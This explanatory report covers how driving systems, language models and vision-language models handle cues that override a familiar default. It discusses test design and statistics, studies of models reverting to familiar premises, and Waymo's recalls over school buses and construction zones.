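System A has a conflict accuracy of 50%, while System B's is 98%. But System B makes a false override in 30% of look-alikes and releases too late in 20% of cases where the officer has left. More training on officers might help System A but make System B worse.

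Suppose System A also answered the questions about the officer correctly in 294 of the 300 conflict cases. Then at least 144 of its 150 errors in those cases are precedence failures, so a better camera would fix at most six.

To compare precedence failures between systems, the tester should count, for each system, only the cases in which it recognised the cue. For example, in Kim and colleagues' results, GPT-4o and a weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL, both named the gesture correctly about 45 percentage points more often than they chose the right response. But Qwen named fewer gestures correctly and chose the right response by luck more often. Among the gestures each model named correctly, GPT-4o chose the wrong response about 46% of the time and Qwen about 59%.

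The direction of the errors also matters. In 20.4% of all items, GPT-4o failed to intervene when it should have, and in 2.9% it intervened needlessly. For Qwen, the figures were 1.9% and 33.1%.

It also helps to calculate what a simple rule would score. In the same study, a rule that ignored the image and always gave the most common answer for the setting was right 58.3% of the time, more often than any of the models. At the junction, the simple rules to compare against are "always follow the light", "always stop" and "obey anyone who waves".

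Finally, a test should allow the system to be unsure. For example, if an officer's gesture at a green light is unreadable, the right response is to wait. Kim and colleagues included an answer option for situations that needed checking, which was correct for 1,200 of their 4,800 items. Three of the five models never chose it, and Qwen chose it 16 times.

### How many conflict cases are enough?

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may still make some on the road. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

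(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If a system has no failures in 300 conflict cases, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 475 cases in total.

At the example junction, where an officer appears in 1 crossing in 100, a car would have to make about 30,000 crossings to meet 300 conflict cases. If officers appeared in 1 crossing in 10,000, it would need three million. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) notes that the same is true of crashes, since the number of randomly sampled tests needed to estimate an event's probability grows without limit as the event gets rarer.

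The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 300 conflict cases consist of ten scenes with 30 small variations of each, and the system tends to get all the variations of a scene right or all of them wrong, the test provides little more evidence than ten cases would, and the bound is about 30%. *SafeGesture* has 4,800 items but only 48 combinations of gesture and setting, each with one correct response, so it calculates its margins of error from the 48 combinations. Cercola and colleagues similarly treated their 144 obstacle scenes as coming from six sites, and repeated the test at six new ones.

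### Texture against shape

The best-known conflict test in machine learning sets an object's shape against its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They first tested each cue separately and kept only the objects and textures that all four of their networks classified correctly. They then showed 1,280 combined images to the networks and to ten people, who had to choose one of 16 categories.

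Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, chose the texture 77.9% of the time. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

People were told that there was no right or wrong answer, so the experiment measured which cue they preferred. In a second version, which was closer to an override, ten other people saw the same images and were told to ignore the shape and name the texture. They still showed a substantial bias towards shape.

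Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the combined images favoured texture. The texture covered the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupied only part of it. People answered by clicking on icons showing the objects' outlines, which may have favoured shape.

A tester can easily mistake a difference in cue strength for a preference. Suppose a network would use shape and texture equally if both were equally clear. If every test image has a vivid texture and a faint outline, the network will classify nearly all of them by texture. This result comes from how the images were made, not from a preference for texture.

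Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupted an object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupted the shape of its parts. To reduce texture, they smoothed the surfaces while keeping the edges. The table shows accuracy on the altered images as a share of accuracy on the originals.

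| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |

The network with basic training depended most on local shape, and much less on texture than the earlier result suggested. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces a cue without fully removing it, and that shuffling adds block-like patterns that could confuse a network for reasons other than the reduced cue.

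Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that this method does not fully account for fine texture, but they too criticise the original test, partly because it reports only a ratio. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. A rising shape score may therefore mean only that a network has become worse at using texture, a problem that *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also describes. When Kim, Lee and colleagues showed the two cues in separate images that were about equally easy to recognise, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is almost exactly neutral.

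Testing for an override requires both a suppression test, which measures how much a system depends on a cue, and a conflict test, which shows which cue it follows when two cues call for different actions. For example, a car that obeys officers only when the lights are out would score 100% with the light alone and 100% with the officer alone, but it would get every conflict case wrong.

Unequal strength is also less of a problem for overrides, because the car should obey the officer whenever it can read the signal, however bright the traffic light is. The tester does have to rule out that the signal was too faint to read, by comparing responses with the traffic light off and on, at the same distance and under the same ambient lighting. If a car reads 95% of signals at 30 metres when the traffic light is off, but obeys only half of them at that distance when it is green, poor visibility can't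 explain the difference.

### Representative design and rare cases

Making officers as common as empty junctions goes against Brunswik's principle of *representative design*. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, describe it as sampling an experiment's cases from the environment to which its results should apply. In a 1944 study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The 180 situations sampled this way roughly matched the mix she met in daily life.

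Hammond explains in *Representative Design* (1998) that Brunswik thought psychologists had a double standard. They tested many people so that they could generalise to other people, but often used only one or two situations and generalised to all others. Hammond's rule is that results apply only to the kinds of circumstances the researcher sampled. This also limits the 3/n bound. If all 300 conflict cases take place in daylight, we can't use a perfect score to make claims about officers at night.

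Brunswik warned against using too many improbable cases and against combining cues in ways that never occur in reality. The six conditions risk both. But a small representative sample would contain few officers or none. Dhami and colleagues quote Björkman's 1969 proposal to use samples "biased towards those aspects which are considered important" for coping with the real world. Brunswik also accepted mixed designs, and in one experiment with drawings of faces he left out the unrealistic combinations. For the junction, a mixed design would deliberately include many officers but take their gestures, positions and surroundings from real scenes.

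The tester can then correct for having too many officers by weighting each condition by how often it occurs on the road. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (2016) used it to estimate real-world safety from simulations with unusually many dangerous situations. Each result gets the weight

frequency on the road / frequency in the test.

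Conflict cases make up a sixth of the invented test but 1% of crossings at the example junction, so each one gets a weight of 0.06. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) shows that the weighted estimate is unbiased as long as the test can produce every kind of case that occurs on the road. If the test never includes a certain kind of officer, weighting the other cases can't correct for the omission.

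Suppose 10,000 crossings include 100 conflict cases, 200 look-alikes, 20 crossings just after an officer has left, and 9,680 ordinary crossings. At the error rates in the invented table, System A would make 50 + 4 + 0 = 54 errors, and System B would make 2 + 60 + 4 = 66. With 100 look-alikes instead of 200, System A would make 52 errors and System B would make 36. Which system is more accurate overall therefore depends on how often people on the street look like officers, which the tester has to find out separately.

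Both systems would be more than 99% accurate overall, so the tester still needs to report conflict accuracy separately. The weighted total is also uncertain. Neither system made a mistake in 300 ordinary crossings, but this shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1%, which allows up to 97 errors in 9,680 crossings. For a reliable total, the tester needs far more ordinary cases, which are easy to take from driving records.

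If a system behaves differently because officers are common in the test, weighting the results can't correct for it. In Stroop experiments, people show less interference when conflicts are frequent. A system that keeps learning during the test, or retains information from earlier cases, might also adapt to seeing officers often and do better than it would on the road. The tester can avoid this by resetting the system before each case.

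## Do language models follow a changed premise or fall back on the familiar one?

Language models do both, and which one they do varies widely with the task and the model. They are easiest to lead back to the familiar premise with a problem that closely resembles a famous one, such as the river-crossing puzzle with the larger boat. An override cue can be an altered premise like the one in that puzzle, a document that contradicts a remembered fact, or a photograph of a bird with three legs.

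The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. One winning task asked for a well-known saying with a different last word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies also test models by changing one detail of something familiar.

### Altered problems and puzzles

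*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) presents a set of 164 altered problems. The researchers started with 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 130 from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each, adding an unusual condition that should change both the method and the answer. A stronger model, o4-mini, checked that each variant was consistent, solvable and different from the original, and a person with mathematical expertise reviewed the results. The researchers kept 84 of the 1,100 variants. They made the other 80 problems from ten well-known puzzles by changing or removing a premise so that the answer became trivial.

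One item asks for the smallest value of x⁴ + 4y² + 4z⁴, where x, y and z are positive and xyz = 2. It then adds that x = 1. Without that condition, a standard method works, because the average of four positive numbers is never less than the fourth root of their product. Splitting 4y² into two equal parts gives

x⁴ + 2y² + 2y² + 4z⁴ ≥ 4 × (16x⁴y⁴z⁴)^(1/4) = 8xyz = 16.

The expression equals 16 only when x and y are both √2 and z is 1, which the condition x = 1 rules out. If x = 1, then y = 2/z and the expression becomes 1 + 16/z² + 4z⁴. Its derivative, −32/z³ + 16z³, is zero when z⁶ = 2, so the correct minimum is 1 + 12 × 2^(2/3), or about 20.05.

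A model that answers 16 has solved the familiar problem. The error is a recognition failure if its working never mentions that x = 1, and a precedence failure if its working states that condition.

To separate the two, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each response and judge whether they reflected the altered problem. They then calculated accuracy only for the responses that passed. The table gives those scores, as of May 2025. In each cell, the first number is for a model that answers fairly directly, and the second is for a *reasoning model*, which has learned to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering.

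| Models compared | AIME variants | MATH500 variants | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59% / 49% | 56% / 48% | 41% / 39% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 45% / 33% | 51% / 35% | 74% / 38% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off / on | 46% / 24% | 55% / 27% | 74% / 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 55% / 49% | 61% / 49% | 66% / 52% |
| ChatGPT-4o / o3-mini | 38% / 37% | 43% / 50% | 64% / 59% |
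| ChatGPT-4o / o4-mini | 38% / 31% | 43% / 39% | 64% / 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off / on | 59% / 50% | 57% / 56% | 70% / 69% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 58% / 57% | 42% / 40% | 80% / 66% |

The reasoning model scored lower in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Many of the gaps are small, though, and the margins of error on the mathematics problems are mostly between 5 and 8 percentage points.

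The clearest case is Qwen3-32B on the puzzles. Turning reasoning on made recognition failures rarer, raising the share of responses that reflected the altered premise from 84% to 96%. But accuracy over all responses fell from 68% to 37%, and precedence failures, in which a response reflected the new premise but still gave a wrong answer, rose from about 22% of the total to 59%.

### How far to trust the comparison

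Counting only the responses that passed the check can mislead, because each model is then scored on a different set of responses. QwQ-32B was right on 38% of all its puzzle responses and Qwen2.5-32B on 30%, but QwQ has the slightly lower score in the table. It passed the check far more often (98% against 73%), so its score includes many responses of a kind that Qwen2.5-32B's score leaves out. The check also required part of the response to resemble a step in the correct solution, so a model that noted the new condition and immediately dismissed it might have failed.

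The amount of reasoning also matters. The table's mathematics scores for o4-mini match those Jang and colleagues report for its low-effort setting. At medium effort, it scored 42% on the AIME variants and 52% on the MATH500 variants, better than ChatGPT-4o on both. The results therefore don't show that more reasoning always strengthens the habit.

Some of the items are also flawed. In one sample problem, the answer key includes a value of x that would require dividing by zero, so a model that correctly excludes it would lose the point. Lee, Kim and Lee reused the set in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (January 2026), but removed near-duplicates and items with ambiguous or ill-defined answers, keeping 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles.

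None of this explains away the largest gaps, such as those for the two Qwen3 models. But every model in the table now has successors, so the scores are better evidence of what the failure looks like than of how often models from late 2026 make it.

### Three ways to lose the premise

Jang and colleagues sorted the failures into three kinds. In *interpretation overload*, the model keeps reinterpreting a plain statement until it fits the familiar problem. One puzzle describes a pair of rabbits that are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were temporarily infertile, and answered with the Fibonacci sequence, the well-known solution to the original puzzle about breeding rabbits.

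In *input distrust*, the model treats the unusual condition as a typing or translation error. One puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the model took the word "not" to be a mistake. In such cases the model misjudges whether the override is valid. Allowing for such errors is not unreasonable, since a model that never did so would sometimes follow a premise that nobody intended.

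The third kind is *partial instruction attention*, in which the model uses only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones. Overlooking a condition in this way is a recognition failure.

The researchers also measured how far each response drifted towards the familiar problem. They converted every paragraph into a vector representing its meaning, then calculated the share of paragraphs that were closer to the original solution than to the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed while this share was below about 40%, but dropped sharply above that. When reasoning models answered incorrectly, the share grew as the response went on. A model can start from the new premise and gradually return to the old one, similar to releasing an override too early.

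### Warnings and interruptions

If a model falls back on the familiar premise late in its response, making it stop sooner might help. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B by forcing it to answer after 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Its accuracy on the altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but on the unaltered problems it fell from 73% to 29%. The limit would therefore make the model less useful to anyone who mostly asks ordinary questions.

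Telling the model that the problem contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions as written did less harm. Three versions of this hint raised accuracy on the altered AIME problems, but only to 36–43%, while accuracy on the unaltered ones stayed at 70–76%.

Lee and colleagues gave three small reasoning models a similar warning: "An unusual condition is given. Do not overinterpret." They compared the warning with a method that intervenes while the model is working. The scores are for the 52 mathematics problems they kept.

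| Model (January 2026 results) | No help | Warning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 46.5% | 50.4% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.1% | 47.7% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 56.5% | 67.7% | 58.9% |

The warning helped one model a lot, one perhaps a little and one not at all. Lee and colleagues argue that a warning at the start can prevent an early misreading but can't correct a model that drifts back to the familiar problem later. This fits the drift that Jang and colleagues measured. However, the three models differ in size and training, so the results can't show whether size or training made the warning work for Qwen3-4B.

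When the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents its internal activity at each step, changes suddenly and by an unusually large amount, the intervention checks whether the state has also reversed direction. If it has, the intervention compares it with the states at earlier reversals. A close match suggests that the model is repeating itself without making progress, so the intervention inserts a sentence instructing it to look for a simpler approach. If there is no close match, the inserted sentence instructs the model to check its new direction against the problem.

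Neither sentence adds information about the problem, yet accuracy rose by 2 to 7 percentage points. These gains are modest, since each of the 52 problems is worth almost 2 points. The method has no effect if the model settles on a wrong answer before any large change occurs, and it sometimes sends the model in another wrong direction.

Lee and colleagues also tried ending the response at one of these sudden changes if the model was more than 90% confident in its next token. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 48% to 33%, so high confidence at these points is a poor sign that the model has stopped falling back on the familiar premise.

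### Habits formed within a conversation

The habits described so far came from training, but a model might also form one from the problems it has just solved. Psychologists call the human version a *mental set*. People who have repeatedly succeeded with one method keep using it even when a quicker one is available.

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (January 2025), Haq, Chhaya and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models form a mental set. They used six "shortcut" problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7s and add 5 and 9. They also used six "complex" problems, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, which have no such shortcut. If the models form a mental set, seeing complex problems first should make them worse or slower at the shortcut problems.

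The results show little sign of a mental set. When the models reasoned step by step, seeing the other type of problem first either improved accuracy or left it unchanged. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell in only one of six comparisons, from one correct answer out of six to none. Haq and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning itself reflects a mental set, because the models then took three steps where people need one. But the models took three steps whichever type of problem came first, so the prompt is a simpler explanation than a habit formed during the task. With only six problems per condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

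### When a document contradicts memory

Giving a model a document that contradicts its memory, such as the announcement of a new chief executive, is a cleaner test because the correct answer is in the text and requires no reasoning. Earlier research, reviewed in *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), found that language models often answer from memory when a text contradicts it. They are more likely to follow the text if it is coherent and convincing, or if the memory is weak.

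This is how the outweighing model would behave. The document overrides a weakly remembered fact but may not override a strongly remembered one, even if the user wants the answer to come from the document. Under a switching model, the strength of the memory would no longer matter once the system had established that the document was valid and relevant.

The same review covers studies that looked for this conflict inside the model. Several traced the preference for memory or text to particular attention heads. Another detected the conflict in the activity of the middle layers before the model produced an answer. A model that answers from memory without mentioning the conflict may therefore contain the information it would need to report it. A developer could in principle use that signal to have the model check the document again, though detecting a conflict doesn't establish whether the memory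 or the document is right.

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models in 2026, and most followed a decisive document very reliably. Those tests were easier than the chief executive example because the supplied sources conflicted with each other rather than with a well-known fact.

Two instructions can conflict in a similar way. Suppose a shop gives its chatbot a standing rule never to offer discounts, and a customer later asks for one. The shop's rule ranks higher, but the chatbot's habit of doing what the latest message asks is nearly always right. The models that Jang and colleagues studied in 2025 paid only partial attention to their instructions and tended to use the later or more prominent ones, which would favour the customer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a model identified the more reliable source but did not use that information. A chatbot might similarly be able to state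 which instruction ranks higher and still follow the other. Neither study tested ranked instructions directly, so they show where such a chatbot could fail but not how often.

### Pictures of unusual things

*Vision-language models* answer questions about images. They learn in training what things usually look like, and an altered image can contradict what they learned. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images and asked five of these models neutral questions about them, such as how many legs an animal has. The models, tested in May 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

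| Images | Example of a change | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A bird with three legs | 2% |
| Logos | A fourth stripe on the Adidas logo | 6% |
| Flags | One star or stripe too many | 9% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing | 26% |
| Game boards | One extra row | 2% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that really do differ in size | 51% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22% |

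The average was 17%, and about 76% of all answers matched the familiar but wrong one. The figure for illusions is misleadingly high because those questions had yes-or-no answers and the set included the original illusions as well as the altered ones. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 24%.

All five models scored 100% on unaltered images. This shows that they recognised the subjects but not that they could count, because memory and counting give the same answer for a dog with four legs. Some of the errors may therefore reflect poor counting. But poor counting alone would produce a variety of wrong numbers, so it wouldn't explain why the usual number came up so often.

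Two further results suggest that the models had access to more visual information than they used. Simple classifiers trained on the image-processing parts of vision-language models were 95% accurate on the leg-counting task. And when Vo and colleagues removed the background from the images, the five models' accuracy rose from 17% to 38% and the share of familiar wrong answers fell from 76% to 35%, so the background seems to have helped trigger the familiar answers.

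Asking the models to check their answers, or to rely only on the image, made little difference. Showing them examples of other altered images didn't help either. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on some questions, but accuracy fell again beyond a certain length. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Later results are better, though not directly comparable. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026), Sun, Tu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 was right on 78% of ordinary images and 47% of altered ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71% and 47%. The test covered missing objects, counts, clothing, everyday products and brain scans, and the prompts deliberately reminded the models of what is usual. Cropping or enlarging the relevant part of the image helped these two models, but it had little effect on several open models or made them less accurate.

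In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) gave the model four simple altered drawings in December 2025, including a six-legged cat, and it answered correctly about all four. Four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%, by the same calculation that gives the 3/n rule for larger samples. The cat drawing also carried the words "Count carefully!", a hint that the photographs in the larger test lacked.

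### How models weigh an image against an expectation

Vankadaru and DuTell studied what determines whether a model follows the image or its expectation. In November 2026 they published tests of eleven open models on several hundred unusual pictures, such as a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder instead of a parrot. Each model completed a statement about the picture. The tests included only pictures for which the model gave the usual answer when it saw no image.

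Depending on the model, the answers matched the image in 64% to 82% of cases. This is far above the 17% in the tests by Vo and colleagues, probably in part because naming an eagle is easier than counting the stripes on a logo. Even so, the answers matched the expectation in roughly a fifth to a third of cases.

The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the formula

log-odds that the image wins = a × ln τ − b × π + c.

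Here τ is the clarity of the image (1 if it is unaltered), π is the strength of the model's expectation, and a, b and c are constants estimated for each model. For LLaVA-1.5, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22.

Suppose the image has a 73% chance of winning. According to the formula, blurring it until τ is 0.1 lowers the chance to 57%. Making the expectation 2 units stronger instead lowers it to 64%. Doing both lowers it to 46%, so the expectation wins slightly more often than the image.

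This is the outweighing model again. Vankadaru and DuTell found no meaningful interaction between clarity and expectation. Relying on an expectation makes sense when the image is too blurred to read, but the expectation should not affect the answer when the eagle is plainly visible and the question is about the picture. The formula describes only a general tendency. Clarity and expectation together explained between 3% and 10% of the variation in whether the answer followed the picture or the expectation, so most of the difference between pictures comes from something else.

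The unexpected object was the most important part of the image. Blurring only the eagle, for example, would considerably weaken the image's influence, whereas removing the colour from an equally large area elsewhere had almost no effect. But sharpening the object in a clear image did not help, and cropping the image to the object made most of the open models do worse.

Between 53% and 74% of the way through the models' layers, information about the object reached the point where the model produces its answer. A small set of attention heads then added it to the answer. The models used the same route whether or not the image differed from what they would normally predict, so the researchers found no separate mechanism for resolving conflicts.

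Disabling 20 of these heads reversed the answer in 2% to 25% of the cases where it had followed the image. Strengthening them restored the image-based answer in only 12% to 33% of the cases where it had not. The image's influence is therefore easier to remove than to restore. Other studies that Vankadaru and DuTell review found that the visual evidence is still present inside the model when its answer follows the expectation, which suggests that the model recognizes the evidence but gives the expectation priority.

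They also ran part of the test on three commercial models from late 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. All three sensibly relied less on the image as it became less clear. When the image was cropped to show the unexpected object, they gave the answer the image supported 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 30% to 51% for a random crop of the same size. This suggests that current models can usually report an unusual object when they see it on its own, but it doesn't measure how often they overlook it in a full scene.

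### Stroop-type tests

In the human Stroop task, a word that people should ignore interferes with naming a colour. Vo and colleagues did something similar by adding the subject's name to their altered images, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes. Accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 percentage points, although the name has no bearing on the number of stripes. The name interferes only by strengthening the association with three stripes, whereas the colour word in a Stroop task is itself a wrong answer.

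A proper Stroop test also needs two cues that the model can read equally well, and an instruction to follow one of them. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) comes close to meeting the first requirement. Each image contained two conflicting visual cues, and almost all the models could recognise at least one of them more than 90% of the time. When the prompt favoured neither cue, the preferred cue usually differed between models, and even between sizes of the same model.

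Only three preferences were the same in every model tested. One was for the foreground over the background, which would help when an officer is standing in front of a traffic light. For most other pairs of cues, developers who replace one model with another can't assume the new one will favour the same cue, so they have to run the conflict tests again.

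## What has happened when driverless cars met temporary traffic control?

Driverless cars have driven past stopped school buses, into closed freeway lanes and, once, towards a gap between police cars that were holding back traffic. The best-documented cases involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which has described several of them in recall filings with NHTSA. Waymo owns all of its cars, so a recall is usually a software update.

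| Date | What happened | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2025 | Cars slowed or stopped for school buses, then drove on too soon | Precedence |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information | Recognition, by the remote worker |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps | Recognition |
| 18 May 2026 | Cars drove between cones into freeway construction zones | Recognition, precedence or both |
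| 5 November 2026 | Cars entered a closed section of freeway | Unclear |
| 6 November 2026 | A car tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic | Unclear |

Waymo does not say in the filings which parts of the software were learned and which its engineers wrote. The cases therefore show how a car in service can fail to follow an override, but not that training caused the failure.

### School buses

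Drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The features conflict with the rule when a car is waiting for a bus and the software determines that the car is in the bus's way. Waymo explains in its December 2025 filing with NHTSA that some cars then drove on to clear the path.

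The cars already had features for making way, but according to Waymo, the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached much of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Using the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a waiting car was blocking a priority vehicle.

The chance of this error at a stopped bus is a product of two probabilities:

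P(drives on) = P(software determines that the car is in the way) × P(drives on, given that determination).

If the software rarely determines that the car is in the way, the car can drive on in most of those cases without anyone noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it drives on in 90% of them. If the software makes that determination at 1 stopped bus in 10,000, the car wrongly passes 9 buses in 100,000. If new predictions raise the rate to 1 in 100, it wrongly passes 900. The software may therefore have prioritized the two goals wrongly long before August, and a test of the older version could have found almost nothing unless the tester deliberately set those goals against each other.

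After Waymo's fix, the software no longer prioritizes making way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. The update also included other improvements around school buses, but Waymo does not mention reversing the change to the predictions.

This is a fairly clear precedence failure, because the cars had begun to respond to the bus before they drove on. In the earliest known event, on 22 September 2025, a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo knew of no collisions and of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November.

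The explanation may not cover every incident. NHTSA had begun investigating in October after a media report about a car that came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. The car crossed in front of the bus, close to students getting off, and then turned left past the stop arm on the other side. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA describes this manoeuvre without giving a cause and asks Waymo to explain the decisions behind each incident.

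### Why NHTSA returned to the school-bus problem

Waymo installed the fix gradually across its fleet between 5 and 17 November 2025, and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo had said the software was updated, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of the cars involved may still have been running the old version.

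That can't explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights on and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistance worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

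The car stopped and waited, but the worker misread the scene. Making way for the bus does not seem to have played a part, and changing the software's priorities would not have prevented the mistake.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query examines whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters reported the query on 9 November, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on NHTSA's own document, says it opened on 6 November. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

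The fix may have reduced incidents even if most of them came after it, because the period after it is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. NHTSA has not made the total public, but in an invented example with 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the twelve months after, 60% would have come after it even though the monthly number had dropped from 10 to 2.5. The real count does show that cars kept passing school buses after the fix, and the January incident shows one way this could happen even if the new priority worked as intended.

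### Construction zones

In a construction zone, temporary signs, cones and barriers override the permanent layout of the road. Work-zone crashes killed 850 people in the United States in 2024, according to Federal Highway Administration figures cited in *SAGE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a precedence failure), or it did not recognise the construction zone, or both.

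The April events, all in Phoenix, are the easier ones to classify. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo states that the cars did not recognise the signs. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detect and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo again gives both causes, but doesn't say how many cars each one applies to or what the other hazards were. It would be a precedence failure if a car detected the cones but drove between them to avoid, say, a vehicle braking ahead, and a recognition failure if the car treated the move as an ordinary lane change. The two could look the same from outside.

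Waymo's April improvements may have helped little in May because the override cue was different. A sign at the entrance to a ramp and a row of cones along a lane can both mean the road is closed, but a system that reads the sign correctly may still misread the cones.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. In the first version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo said only that the planned software changes would help its cars detect and avoid construction zones better. The amended version of 2 July is more specific and addresses both causes. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car down when it may be in one.

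Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertainty on a freeway, because a lower speed gives the car more time to react if there are workers ahead and does little harm if there aren't, provided that the traffic behind can adjust. At a junction, however, creeping forward at a third of normal speed is a bad compromise between stopping and going.

Waymo also made changes outside the driving software. It now does more to identify planned construction zones in advance, which helps even if the car would not recognise the signs, but only when somebody has announced the closure. Remote workers can also do more to help a car that has entered a zone, although they make mistakes too, as in the January school-bus incident.

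### Closed lanes, a traffic break and a freeway ban

The June update did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury.

On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car on Interstate 280 met a *traffic break*, in which the California Highway Patrol slows and holds traffic behind its patrol cars while somebody clears a hazard, in this case debris on the road.

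Potter describes video of the encounter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car approached the stopped traffic, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap to block the car, which eventually rejoined the line. According to Rivers, it had also driven briefly onto the shoulder.

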